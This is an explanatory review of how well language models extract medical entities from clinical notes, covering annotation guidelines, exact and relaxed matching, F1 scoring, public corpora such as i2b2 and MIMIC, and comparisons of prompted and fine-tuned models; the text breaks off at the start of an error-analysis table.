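# How reliably language models extract medical entities from clinical notes, and how annotation guidelines shape the results

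## What is extracted from a clinical note, and how is the result scored?

Clinical entity extraction is the task of finding every mention of certain categories, such as diseases, symptoms, drugs, tests and procedures, in the free text of clinical notes. Doctors, nurses and other staff write these notes while caring for a patient. They include discharge summaries, progress notes, triage notes and radiology reports. Early extraction programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and later ones on machine learning. Hospitals and researchers now also use language models, which are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text.

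Researchers score a program by comparing its output with human-approved annotations of the same notes. The score depends on the program, but also on what the annotators decided to mark, whether they started with unmarked notes or a software tool's suggestions, and how the comparison treats output that is almost correct.

### What clinical notes are like

Many clinical notes are very short. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) contains 4.26 million notes from the emergency departments of two Italian hospitals, with a median length of 14 words. One verbless example, translated into English, begins "Patient alert, at times confused, currently relatively calm" and then lists an absence of pain, a blood pressure, a pulse and an oxygen saturation. Other kinds of hospital notes can be far longer. Some of the notes used in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu,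 Zuo and colleagues, 2024) came from an intensive-care database and were about 2,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

Clinical notes of any length are full of abbreviations. *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of German hospital discharge summaries, found at least one abbreviation in 92.0% of diagnosis sections, and abbreviations made up 14.5% of all the words there. In *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) attribute the use of abbreviations to time pressure. They add that clinical notes, unlike scientific papers, rarely spell out a short form at its first use, and that its meaning can vary between specialties or hospitals.

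"MS" is a common example of an ambiguous abbreviation. It can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, medical student or mental status, according to Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Kugic and colleagues add morphine sulfate and mass spectrometry. An extraction program therefore has to mark "MS" as a disease in one note, mark it as a drug in another, and ignore it where it means medical student. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* cites a study in which general practitioners routinely misread six common abbreviations in hospital discharge summaries. A language model can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a model rewriting a prescription for the antidepressant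 escitalopram turned "n3", a package size, into "three times a day".

Levy and colleagues analyze one typical line, "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". The reader has to know how cancer is treated to work out that "Pt" means the patient rather than a physical therapist, "carbo" means the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, "ia" means into an artery rather than into a joint, "TNBC" means triple-negative breast cancer, and "dc" means stopping the drug rather than sending the patient home.

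Notes also mention many problems that the patient does not have, because clinicians record what they have asked about and ruled out. In the training notes that Hu, Zuo and colleagues took from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas, annotators marked 85,457 medical problems and 46,218 links between a problem and a negating word, or about 54 links for every 100 problems. In the training notes from the intensive-care database, there were about 20 per 100. If a program collected disease names but ignored negation, the resulting research database would list many illnesses that the patients did not have.

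Researchers extract information from clinical notes because much of it may appear nowhere else in the record. Levy and colleagues name several uses for it, including matching patients to clinical trials, learning about drug side effects in ordinary practice, and assembling groups of similar patients for studies of past outcomes. For example, a drug-safety study for the US Food and Drug Administration looks for neuropsychiatric events in asthma patients who start taking montelukast. The Sentinel Initiative's *Annotation Guidelines* (2024) list what to look for in the notes, including irritability and bad dreams. A doctor may well mention these symptoms in a note without entering a diagnosis code.

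### Entities, spans and the answer key

An invented sentence is enough to show the parts of the task:

> Patient with severe left knee pain denies fever; takes metformin 500 mg for type 2 diabetes.

An entity is a mention of something that belongs to a defined type. For example, "metformin" is an entity of the type drug. Its span is the exact stretch of text it occupies, here the nine letters of the word. The entity schema is the list of types used in a task, and schemas vary widely in size. A widely used schema from 2010 has three types: problems, treatments and tests. The Sentinel guidelines define 58, including montelukast, snoring and living alone. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) compared models on a corpus of Japanese case reports whose schema has 113 types, some of which distinguish a finding in the patient from the same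 finding in another person.

Clinical entities often have unclear boundaries. In ordinary text, most entities are names of people, places and organisations, which capital letters help to identify. Clinical entities are mostly common phrases, and one can contain another. In an example from Levy and colleagues, the whole phrase "dirty UA" is a finding (an abnormal urine screen), while "UA" alone is a procedure (urinalysis). Projects therefore write annotation guidelines, which set out what to mark, where a span begins and ends, and which type to give it. Under the Sentinel guidelines, annotators mark every mention, even a repeated or negated one, use as few words as possible, and leave out punctuation. Some rules are very specific, such as the one against marking a corticosteroid as inhaled if the note doesn't mention how the patient takes it.

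If the guidelines require annotators to mark the whole phrase describing a problem, including its severity and location in the body, to mark problems the patient denies, and to leave the dose out of a drug's span, an annotator will mark four entities in the knee-pain sentence: "severe left knee pain", "fever", "metformin" and "type 2 diabetes". These annotations become the answer key, also called the gold standard or reference standard, once people approve them. Other guidelines would produce a different key for the same sentence, and so a different score for the same model.

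This key includes "fever" although the patient has no fever. Many projects record the absence with a second label on the entity. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes the 2010 scheme, in which annotators classed each problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or not associated with the patient. Some projects also map each entity to a code in a medical vocabulary, so that "TNBC" and "triple-negative breast cancer" get the same code. The vocabulary that Levy and colleagues used has more than 400,000 concepts. A score for entity extraction alone covers neither of these steps, so a program can earn full credit for finding "fever" and still wrongly record that the patient has one.

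Making an answer key is slow. Levy and colleagues report that a single note can hold over a hundred annotations, and the clinically trained people who can interpret it have little spare time. Many projects therefore use pre-annotation, in which a software tool marks the text first and annotators then accept, change or delete its suggestions and add what it missed. In Levy and colleagues' system, a suggested entity appears with a box around it, and one click accepts it. Pre-annotation saves effort but risks anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion sways the annotator's judgement. Projects may also add expert review, in which people with clinical training check and correct the annotations.

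Two careful annotators following the same guidelines will still sometimes mark a note differently. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators working independently mark the same text in the same way. The usual method treats one annotator's work as the answer key and scores the other's against it. If one annotator marks "severe left knee pain" and the other only "knee pain", but they agree on the remaining three entities, then three of each annotator's four entities match and the agreement is 0.75. The score is the same whichever annotator's work is the key.

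*A clinical trials corpus annotated with UMLS entities* used this method on 124 texts, about a tenth of its material, rather than the better-known kappa statistic, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by guessing. Annotators who choose their own spans would hardly ever pick the same one by chance, so kappa has little to correct. *ContextD*, a study of Dutch clinical text, used kappa because its task was narrower. The terms were already marked, and the annotators only had to choose labels such as negated or not negated.

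Agreement between human annotators is a useful baseline for judging a model. If trained annotators agree with one another at 0.75, a model that scores 0.75 differs from the reference annotations about as much as a second annotator would.

### How a model gives its answer

Two kinds of model extract entities, and their outputs differ. An encoder model, such as one from the well-known BERT family, labels each token in the text. The usual labels are B for the beginning of an entity, I for inside and O for outside. In the knee-pain sentence, "severe" should receive B-problem, "left", "knee" and "pain" I-problem, "denies" O, and "fever" B-problem. A B label and any I labels that directly follow it mark one span. Because the model only labels words in the note, it cannot return an entity that the note does not contain.

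A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writes new text in reply to an instruction, and its answer can take more than one form. Han and colleagues asked for a list in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with the type and words of each entity. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, asked instead for a copy of the input with tags marking the start and end of each entity. These tags preserve each entity's position, so a researcher can convert them into the same labels that an encoder model produces.

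A list of entities doesn't show where each one occurs in the text. If "pain" occurs twice in a sentence and once in the list, nobody can tell which mention the model found. Han and colleagues therefore counted each combination of type and wording only once per sentence, for the encoder models as well, which reduced the 15,119 annotated mentions in their test set to 12,919. A generative model can also alter the wording or add something that is not in the note. Han and colleagues kept such items among the predictions, so they could count against the model. In a sentence with dozens of entities, a generative model may also reach its limit on output length before it finishes the list, a problem encoder models don't have because they don't generate one.

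Models also differ in how much task-specific information they are given. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher gives a generative model only instructions. Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples; Hu, Chen and colleagues used one or five. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on annotated examples of the task; Han and colleagues used 1,672 annotated sentences. Encoder models need fine-tuning before they can do the task because they do not follow written instructions. Comparisons of encoder and generative models therefore often set a fine-tuned encoder against a generative model that has only been prompted.

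### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring begins with three counts. A true positive is an extracted entity that matches one in the answer key. A false positive is an extracted entity that matches nothing in the key, and a false negative is an entity in the key that the model failed to return. From these counts come the three measures that nearly every study reports:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

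Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of extracted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of entities in the key that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does. For example, a model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. None of these formulas uses true negatives, which are the spans of text that the model correctly left unmarked. A sentence contains so many possible spans that there is no sensible way to count true negatives.

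What counts as a match is a separate choice. Exact matching requires the same span and the same type. Relaxed matching accepts overlapping spans of the same type. Suppose a model reads the knee-pain sentence and returns four entities, all with the right types:

| Answer key | Model's output | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe left knee pain | knee pain | no match | match |
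| fever | fever | match | match |
| metformin | metformin 500 mg | no match | match |
| type 2 diabetes | type 2 diabetes | match | match |

Under exact matching there are two true positives, "fever" and "type 2 diabetes". "Knee pain" and "metformin 500 mg" are false positives, and the two entities in the key that they nearly matched are false negatives. Precision and recall are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.50. Under relaxed matching all four entities match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00.

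Exact matching counts each wrong boundary as two errors. If the model had returned only "fever" and "type 2 diabetes" and missed the knee pain and the metformin, its precision would be 2/2, its recall 2/4 and its exact F1 0.67. The model therefore scores higher if it misses a drug than if it includes the drug's dose, although most people who want a list of the patient's medicines would prefer the drug with its dose to no drug at all.

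Relaxed matching, by contrast, is too lenient. One shared word is enough, so "pain" alone would earn full credit for "severe left knee pain", and so would "left knee" if the model labeled it a problem. Whether that matters depends on how the results are used. Including the dose in a medication span doesn't affect a count of patients who take metformin, but omitting "left" is a serious error if the results are used to identify which knee to operate on.

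Exact and relaxed matching can also give very different scores on real output. When Hu, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a basic prompt and a set of sample notes, its F1 was 0.514 under exact matching and 0.804 under relaxed matching. An F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule, and "relaxed" can refer to different rules. Hu, Chen and colleagues accept any overlap in the text. Han and colleagues, who had no positions to compare, accept a match only if one wording contains all of the other. "Severe left knee" and "knee pain" would match under the first rule but not the second.

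Researchers who evaluate several entity types must also decide how to combine the results. Most pool the counts from all types and compute a single F1, the micro-average, in which common types dominate. The alternative is to compute F1 for each type and take the mean, the macro-average, in which a rare type counts as much as a common one. The test notes of Hu, Chen and colleagues contained 199 problems, 50 tests and 35 treatments. A model that found every problem and test but no treatments, and made no other mistake, would have a micro-averaged F1 of 0.93 on those notes and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.67. The two averages can differ more with a schema of 113 types, and Han and colleagues excluded from their macro-average every type with fewer than 20 distinct examples in the test set.

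### The public collections of notes

Privacy law keeps most clinical notes inside the hospital, so much of the research uses a few collections that outsiders can obtain.

The i2b2 collections are named after Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside, a research centre in Boston with US government funding that released notes without identifying details for a series of competitions. Harvard Medical School took over the series and renamed it National NLP Clinical Challenges, or n2c2, according to the n2c2 site. The schema of problems, treatments and tests comes from the 2010 competition. n2c2's *Data Sets* lists the original 2010 collection as 349 training and 477 test reports from hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh notes are no longer included, and *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* counts 170 training and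 256 test notes without them. A 2018 competition on drugs and their side effects used 505 discharge summaries.

Those 505 came from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers about 60,000 intensive-care admissions between 2001 and 2012, according to *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*. For the fourth version, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) released 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. The notes come without marked entities, so each research group that wants an answer key has to make its own. Beth Israel Deaconess also supplied part of the 2010 i2b2 notes, so the two collections are not fully independent.

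MTSamples is a public website of sample medical reports. Descriptions of their origin differ. *BRIDGE* (2025) describes them as transcriptions of medical dictations, and *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) describes them as de-identified clinical notes. Hu, Chen and colleagues used 163 discharge summaries from the site, annotated under the 2010 i2b2 guidelines, and call them fully synthetic. It is therefore uncertain how many of the reports were written by clinicians about real patients.

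## How accurate are language models with instructions alone, and after training on annotated notes?

On one set of Japanese test sentences, the best language model given only instructions reached a relaxed F1 of 0.337. The best model fine-tuned on 1,672 annotated sentences reached 0.914. Other comparisons have also favored fine-tuning, but by smaller margins. Part of the difference arises because some prompts contain little information about the reference annotations.

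### Early tests of prompting

In *Few-shot clinical entity recognition in English, French and Spanish*, Naguib, Tannier and Névéol (2024) compared 13 generative models with 16 encoder models on 14 public datasets, eight of them clinical or biomedical. They assumed that a project could annotate only 100 sentences, which takes one to two hours. They trained the encoder models on those sentences. They did not train the generative models, but included five or ten of the sentences in each prompt as worked examples. They chose the prompt wording by testing options on the same 100 sentences.

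The best encoder beat the best generative model on all eight clinical and biomedical datasets. On US discharge summaries, the best encoder scored 0.480 and the best generative model 0.309, while an encoder trained on the full training set reached 0.712. The gap was much smaller on ordinary text from English Wikipedia, where the entities are people, places and organisations. There the best encoder scored 0.790 and the best generative model 0.756. The encoders also produced 10 to 50 times less carbon emissions.

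Naguib and colleagues concluded that prompting was not yet suited to clinical extraction, though they thought the output could be good enough for pre-annotation. The generative models they tested, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were all freely downloadable and released by 2024. They did not determine how the same models would perform after fine-tuning.

### Nine generative models before and after training

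Han and colleagues answered that question with newer models and a far more detailed schema of 113 entity types. They used Japanese case reports from iCorpus, a collection on rare diseases. The test set had 433 sentences from 36 documents, with an average of about 30 different entities per sentence.

The two encoder models were UTH-BERT, which was first trained on Japanese clinical records, and NICT-BERT, which was first trained on Japanese Wikipedia. The nine generative models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and had between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Han and colleagues tested each generative model with a prompt alone and again after fine-tuning. They trained every model three times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

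| Model | Instructions alone, relaxed F1 | After fine-tuning, relaxed F1 | After fine-tuning, exact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTH-BERT (encoder) | – | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| NICT-BERT (encoder) | – | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.273 | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Med42-70B | 0.136 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.337 | 0.908 | 0.871 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.319 | 0.907 | 0.871 |
| SIP-jmed-13B | 0.025 | 0.899 | 0.859 |
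| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.235 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| LLM-jp-4-32B | 0.150 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 0.038 | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 | 0.780 |

With instructions alone, no generative model scored close to the encoders. Han and colleagues tested two other models, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, only in this way, and they scored 0.300 and 0.265. Every fine-tuned generative model except the smallest beat both encoders. Chance in the choice of test documents is unlikely to explain this, because even LLM-jp-3.1-13B, the weakest of the eight that did, led UTH-BERT by 0.048 in a single training run (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.078).

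A model's score before training poorly predicted its score afterwards. SIP-jmed-13B rose from 0.025 to 0.899, within 0.02 of models whose initial scores were more than ten times higher. Size also made little difference between the 27-billion-parameter models and the best 70-billion-parameter one, which scored less than 0.01 higher after training. A hospital that can annotate a few thousand sentences would therefore learn little from ranking candidate models by their scores with instructions alone.

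These figures come from published case reports, which contain fewer private abbreviations and broken sentences than routine notes. Han and colleagues call for tests on ordinary hospital records before anyone relies on the results in practice.

### What the zero-shot prompt left out

The prompt, printed in the study's appendix, gives the model the role of an expert in extracting entities from Japanese clinical text, lists 109 category names, and requires every matching expression in JSON. Each expression must be as short as possible and copied exactly from the text. The prompt does not define any category or include a worked example.

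Some of the names are clear enough, such as "drug" and "clinical_test". Others are internal codes of the annotation project, including "item", "detail", "PN-None-patient", "judge-None-others" and "quality_progress-recover-patient". A reader who had never seen the project's guidelines could only guess what these cover. The prompt also told models not to output the Japanese word for "none", presumably to prevent empty entries, but that word is the correct answer for 56 items in the test set. These items make up less than half a percent of the answer key, so the conflict hardly changes the scores.

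The 0.337 therefore measures how well a model can guess an annotation scheme from a list of names, not how well it would do with the guidelines a human annotator receives. The encoders and the fine-tuned models had a large advantage here, because 1,672 annotated sentences showed them how the project used most of its categories. Han and colleagues did not test a prompt with definitions or examples, so their study doesn't show how much these would narrow the gap.

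MedGemma-27B, which had the best zero-shot score, returned 17.9 entities per sentence, while the iCorpus answer key had 29.8. Its precision was 0.448 and its recall 0.269. Even if all of its answers had been correct, its recall would have been only 0.60 and its F1 0.75. The key includes units, times, numerical values and mentions of persons, and a model that applies the ordinary meaning of "medical entity" may well omit many of these even when the instructions list them.

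### Output length can reverse the ranking

The limit on output length strongly affected the generative models' scores. Han and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models with a limit of 900 tokens and with a larger one, which was 4,096 tokens for most models and 2,600 for two of them. The eight larger models scored between 0.817 and 0.830 at 900 tokens, below both encoders, and between 0.882 and 0.914 with the larger limit, above both.

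Each model hit the lower limit before finishing 79 to 87 of the 433 sentences. These sentences, about a fifth of the total, held about half of all the entities because a typical one contained around 80 entities. The eight larger models found 57% to 59% of the entities in these sentences and 91% to 94% of those in the rest.

Long, crowded sentences might also be harder to analyze, which would lower recall even without a length limit. UTH-BERT, an encoder with no such limit, had a recall of 0.798 on the sentences where Med42-70B hit the limit, compared with 0.848 elsewhere. The length limit therefore seems to account for most of the loss, and sentence difficulty for a small part. Scores were still rising at the top of the range, with Llama-3.3-70B gaining another 0.017 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

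If the limit had stayed at 900 tokens, encoders would have looked like the better choice for this task. When a schema produces many entities, comparisons that do not report the limit, or how many answers reached it, are hard to interpret.

Badly formed output mattered much less. Han and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test with software that blocks any token that would break the JSON format or use a category outside the list. This changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine models. All the answers from the best model, MedGemma-27B, were already readable, and only about 3% of its entities had an unlisted category.

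The restriction reduced accuracy for the other two models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. LLM-jp-4-32B fell from 0.150 to zero because the software forced its reasoning into the answer format. When Han and colleagues let it reason freely and restricted only the final answer, it scored 0.172, although it also had more tokens to work with. Enforced JSON makes results easier to load into a database, but it did not make the extraction more accurate.

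### Accuracy and cost on English notes

The unusual schema might partly explain the Japanese results. Hu, Zuo and colleagues used a much simpler one, with four main types (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments), on 1,588 English notes from four sources. They fine-tuned every model, so their study compares generative models with encoders after both were trained on annotated notes. Most of the training notes came from UT Physicians, and all the i2b2 notes were reserved for testing the models on unfamiliar sources.

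| Test notes | Training notes from the same source | LLaMA-3-70B, exact F1 | BERT, exact F1 | LLaMA-3-70B, relaxed F1 | BERT, relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.911 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

The generative model led by about one percentage point with more than a thousand annotated notes from the same source, by around four where training notes were few, and by seven on i2b2. About half of the i2b2 lead disappears under relaxed matching, so much of it comes from marking entity boundaries correctly. LLaMA-3-8B did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter version, with exact-match F1 scores of 0.929 on UT Physicians notes and 0.852 on i2b2.

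A one-point difference is small compared with the errors in the annotations used to score the models. Hu, Zuo and colleagues checked 40 sentences from each source by hand and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%. In these cases, the models had marked entities that the annotators missed. The generative models had a clearer advantage on a second task, linking details such as a negation, a dose or a body part to the right entity. Their largest lead over BERT on this task was 12.5 points, on MTSamples.

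Models reached useful accuracy after training on a small number of notes. In a separate experiment, Hu, Zuo and colleagues trained LLaMA and BERT on the 25 MIMIC-III notes alone, and both reached an exact F1 of 0.82 on other MIMIC-III notes. This still took a substantial amount of annotation, because the 25 notes are long and together contain about 6,100 marked entities of the four types.

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a richer schema of 19 entity types. The study used 200 annotated progress notes for training and 1,000 for testing. The best model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B, reached an F1 of 0.864 with lenient matching. Ordinary fine-tuning raised recall but led models to extract too much. A second stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer better answers over worse ones,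 restored precision and kept most of the gain in recall. A hospital can run a model of this size on its own hardware, without sending the notes elsewhere.

The main drawback of large generative models is that they are slow. On the 175 test notes of Hu, Zuo and colleagues, BERT took about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor, LLaMA-3-8B about 26 minutes on one, and LLaMA-3-70B about 2.2 hours on two. At the speeds measured on i2b2 notes, processing a million notes would take about 19 days with BERT and more than a year with LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA-3-70B also used more energy on the test notes, 0.81 kilowatt-hours compared with 0.03 for BERT.

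The difference in computing was smaller for training. LLaMA-3-8B took 38.6 processor-hours to train and BERT took 96.8, because BERT needed twenty passes through the data and LLaMA only two. LLaMA-3-70B took 273.5. Hu, Zuo and colleagues recommend BERT where a hospital has many annotated notes, and generative models where it has few. That seems right for a research database built from millions of notes, where one point of F1 would rarely justify twenty times the computing. For a few thousand notes, either model needs little computing.

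### Medical and general-purpose models

Developers have made medical versions of many language models by training them further on medical text or medical questions. Han and colleagues compared how well medical and general models extract medical entities, using three pairs, each with one model of each kind and both the same size.

After fine-tuning, the differences between the medical models and their general-purpose counterparts were small. With the same output limit, SIP-jmed-13B beat LLM-jp-3.1-13B by 0.007 to 0.008 in all three training runs. Med42-70B trailed Llama-3.3-70B by 0.004 in all three runs. MedGemma-27B was behind Gemma-3-27B in one run and ahead in two.

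Without fine-tuning, the results varied more. MedGemma outscored Gemma by 0.018 under relaxed matching and by 0.052 under exact matching, the best result for a medical model in the study. Med42 scored half as high as Llama. It also returned 569 entities with categories outside the list, compared with 173 for Llama, so it seems to have followed the instructions less closely. Med42 is built on an earlier version of Llama than the one it was compared with, which may explain part of the gap.

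General models also did better than medical ones in two comparisons. Among encoders, NICT-BERT, trained on Wikipedia, did slightly better than UTH-BERT, trained on clinical records. Among the prompted models that Naguib and colleagues tested in 2024, the general Mistral-7B scored higher than the medical BioMistral-7B on seven of the eight clinical and biomedical datasets.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different conclusion about medical work in general. Across 61 models, including the medically trained MedGemma-27B, and 30 medical benchmarks, medically trained models outperformed their general counterparts. Some of the benchmarks test information extraction, but many consist of exam-style questions, calculations and diagnostic reasoning, where a correct answer depends directly on medical knowledge. Training on medical questions may do little to help a model reproduce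 an annotation project's choices, which is a different skill. Three pairs of models on one Japanese dataset are too few to settle whether medical training helps with extraction, and as Han and colleagues point out, such pairs cannot isolate the effect of medical training from other differences between the models.

### Results for newer commercial models

The open-weight models above are weaker than the best commercial ones. Privacy rules make it harder to send clinical notes to a commercial service, and published tests tend to lag behind model releases.

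de Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, on a public set of 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes with 12 entity types. The prompt named the types and gave one worked example. GPT-5 reached a micro-averaged F1 of 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65. The best fine-tuned encoder, a multilingual model called mmBERT, reached 0.76, but GPT-5 did better than several of the older encoders, including both versions of BERTimbau, a model made for Portuguese.

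The comparison somewhat favours the encoders. De Almeida and colleagues reported each encoder's score at the decision threshold that gave the highest F1, and prompted models have no equivalent adjustment. mmBERT's score also depended on how they divided the notes between training and test sets. It was 0.69 with a simple random split and 0.76 with a split that kept rare entity types in proportion, a difference as large as mmBERT's lead over GPT-5.

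Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its F1 slightly, from 0.66 at the minimal setting to 0.69 at the medium one. The cost per thousand notes rose from about $10 to $84, and the time per note rose from 18 seconds to nearly two minutes. De Almeida and colleagues abandoned the highest setting because it was too slow and expensive.

In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude-fable-5. Both scored an F1 of 0.62, the best in the study, against 0.55 for GPT-5. The models had to decide whether a discharge summary supported a given diagnosis or procedure, which is a different task from marking spans.

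Yang and colleagues made this test hard on purpose. They kept only diagnoses and procedures that hospital coders had assigned to a patient but that two earlier OpenAI models had both judged unrelated to the summary. Medical annotators then checked each case. The final set has 352 positive and 471 negative pairs, and many of the negatives are close in meaning to something in the note. The cases were chosen because models had failed on them, so a score on this test is a poor guide to performance on typical notes.

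F1 is also a poor summary of this test. A program that answered "yes" to every pair would score 0.60, almost as high as the best models, because its recall would be perfect. Its precision would be only 0.43, compared with about 0.61 to 0.63 for the two leading models. Still, the newest models tested made many errors on diagnoses that a note only implies. Both companies have since released stronger models, so current systems may score higher than the 0.62 on this test and GPT-5's 0.69 on the Brazilian notes.

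### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar conventions?

A low zero-shot score has at least two possible explanations. The model may not know enough medicine to recognise the entities, in which case a better model would be needed. Or it may recognise them but mark them differently from the annotators, which clearer instructions could fix.

Some categories in these datasets have little to do with medical knowledge. In the Brazilian notes, the correct label for "2 dias" (two days) is "Concepts & Ideas", and the correct label for a blood-sugar reading is "Phenomena". An experienced doctor would not choose these labels without reading the guidelines. A model cannot work out a rule that the prompt leaves out by reasoning longer, which may be why GPT-5 improved so little with extra reasoning effort.

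*Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) describes an error from a collection of research abstracts with marked disease names. The guidelines say not to mark general words such as "deficiency" when they stand alone. A model marked the word in a sentence about healthy people with an "apparent deficiency" of an enzyme, which counted as an error that knowing what an enzyme deficiency is would not have prevented.

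Scores are also much higher where the categories are clear-cut. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested nine models on extracting entities from patients' posts about their medication, and scored them against an answer key made by physicians. F1 for medication names ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Several models scored far lower on dosage, including Claude Sonnet 4 (0.75) and GPT-5-nano (0.52). Recognising a dosage takes less medical knowledge than recognising a drug name, but it requires a rule for whether phrases such as "half a tablet at night" count. Patient posts are easier to read than clinical notes, so the high scores for drug names may not carry over to notes.

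A little information about the task can greatly improve extraction. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2023), the older model LLaMA 2 13B correctly extracted 148 disease mentions with instructions alone and 449 when the prompt also included one worked example. One example can't teach a model much about diseases, but it may have shown the model what format to use as well as what to mark. The same example made no difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

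Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect from wording in a newer model, GPT-5. In their standard prompt, they explained that a note can support a diagnosis without naming it, for example when a low haemoglobin level points to anaemia. GPT-5 scored 0.56 with that explanation and 0.33 without it, though its medical knowledge was the same both times.

Human annotators also need to learn the conventions. While training their annotators, Hu, Zuo and colleagues compared each of four annotators with the medical student who supervised the work. Agreement ranged from 75.4% to 82.5%, even though the annotators had written guidelines and the schema was far simpler than the Japanese one.

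Unfamiliar conventions cannot explain all the errors. Disagreement over where a span begins and ends is common, and *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 65.2% of a fine-tuned model's errors on a Chinese medical dataset involved boundaries. But the best zero-shot model in the Japanese study scored only 0.337 even under relaxed matching, which forgives most boundary errors. The models in that study must therefore have erred mainly in which phrases they marked and which category they chose.

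Models also misread text in ways that would be wrong under any guideline. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a language model on biomedical passages. In 17.3% of them, the text supported the model's answer and the answer key was incomplete. In more than half, the model used a partial clue or an outcome to infer a broader claim than the passage supported. Yang and colleagues describe a similar error on a discharge summary, where GPT-5 accepted "old myocardial infarction", meaning a past heart attack, for a patient whose doctors were considering a current one and thought it unlikely.

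Fine-tuning teaches a model the output format and the vocabulary of the case reports as well as the annotation conventions, so the jump from 0.337 to above 0.9 may not come from the conventions alone. Format was a serious problem for the weakest models. In the zero-shot test, LLM-jp-3.1-13B ran into its output limit on 152 of the 433 sentences, even though the limit was 3,072 tokens. Two facts still suggest that learning the conventions matters. The 1,672 training sentences seem too few to teach medicine, and NICT-BERT succeeded after learning from Wikipedia and the same sentences.

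Unfamiliar annotation conventions probably account for most of the gap in the Japanese study, since the models were given 109 category names without definitions, but their exact share can't be calculated from the available results. Rescoring the zero-shot answers without regard to category would show how often a model found the right phrase but gave it the wrong category. Giving Japanese physicians the same bare prompt would show how much of the answer key people can reproduce with medical knowledge but no guidelines.

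## What mistakes do the models make?

A model has to find an entity, mark where it begins and ends, give it a type, and return it in a form that software can use. Many projects then record whose finding it is, whether it is present, and which code it has in a medical vocabulary. Errors can arise at every step, as another invented note shows:

> Mother had breast cancer. Patient reports severe chest pain, denies fever. Allergic to penicillin. Takes metformin.

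| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed entity | The output leaves out metformin |
| Spurious entity | "Patient" appears as a medical problem |
| Wrong boundary | "chest pain" instead of "severe chest pain" |
| Wrong type | Metformin appears as a test |
| Type outside the schema | Metformin appears as an "antidiabetic", but the schema only has "drug" |
| Text not in the note | "metformin 500 mg" |
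| Wrong person | The output gives the patient breast cancer |
| Wrong status | Fever appears as present, or penicillin as a current drug |
| Wrong code | Metformin gets another drug's code, or a code that does not exist |

### Missed, spurious and mislabelled entities

Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, counted five kinds of error in the output of five generative models. (NER, or named entity recognition, means entity extraction.) They put worked examples in the prompts and tested the models on 879 abstracts from MedMentions, a collection of research abstracts with 21 entity types. The test abstracts contain 39,201 entities.

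| Model | Correct | Missed | Wrong boundary | Wrong type | Several entities in one span | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
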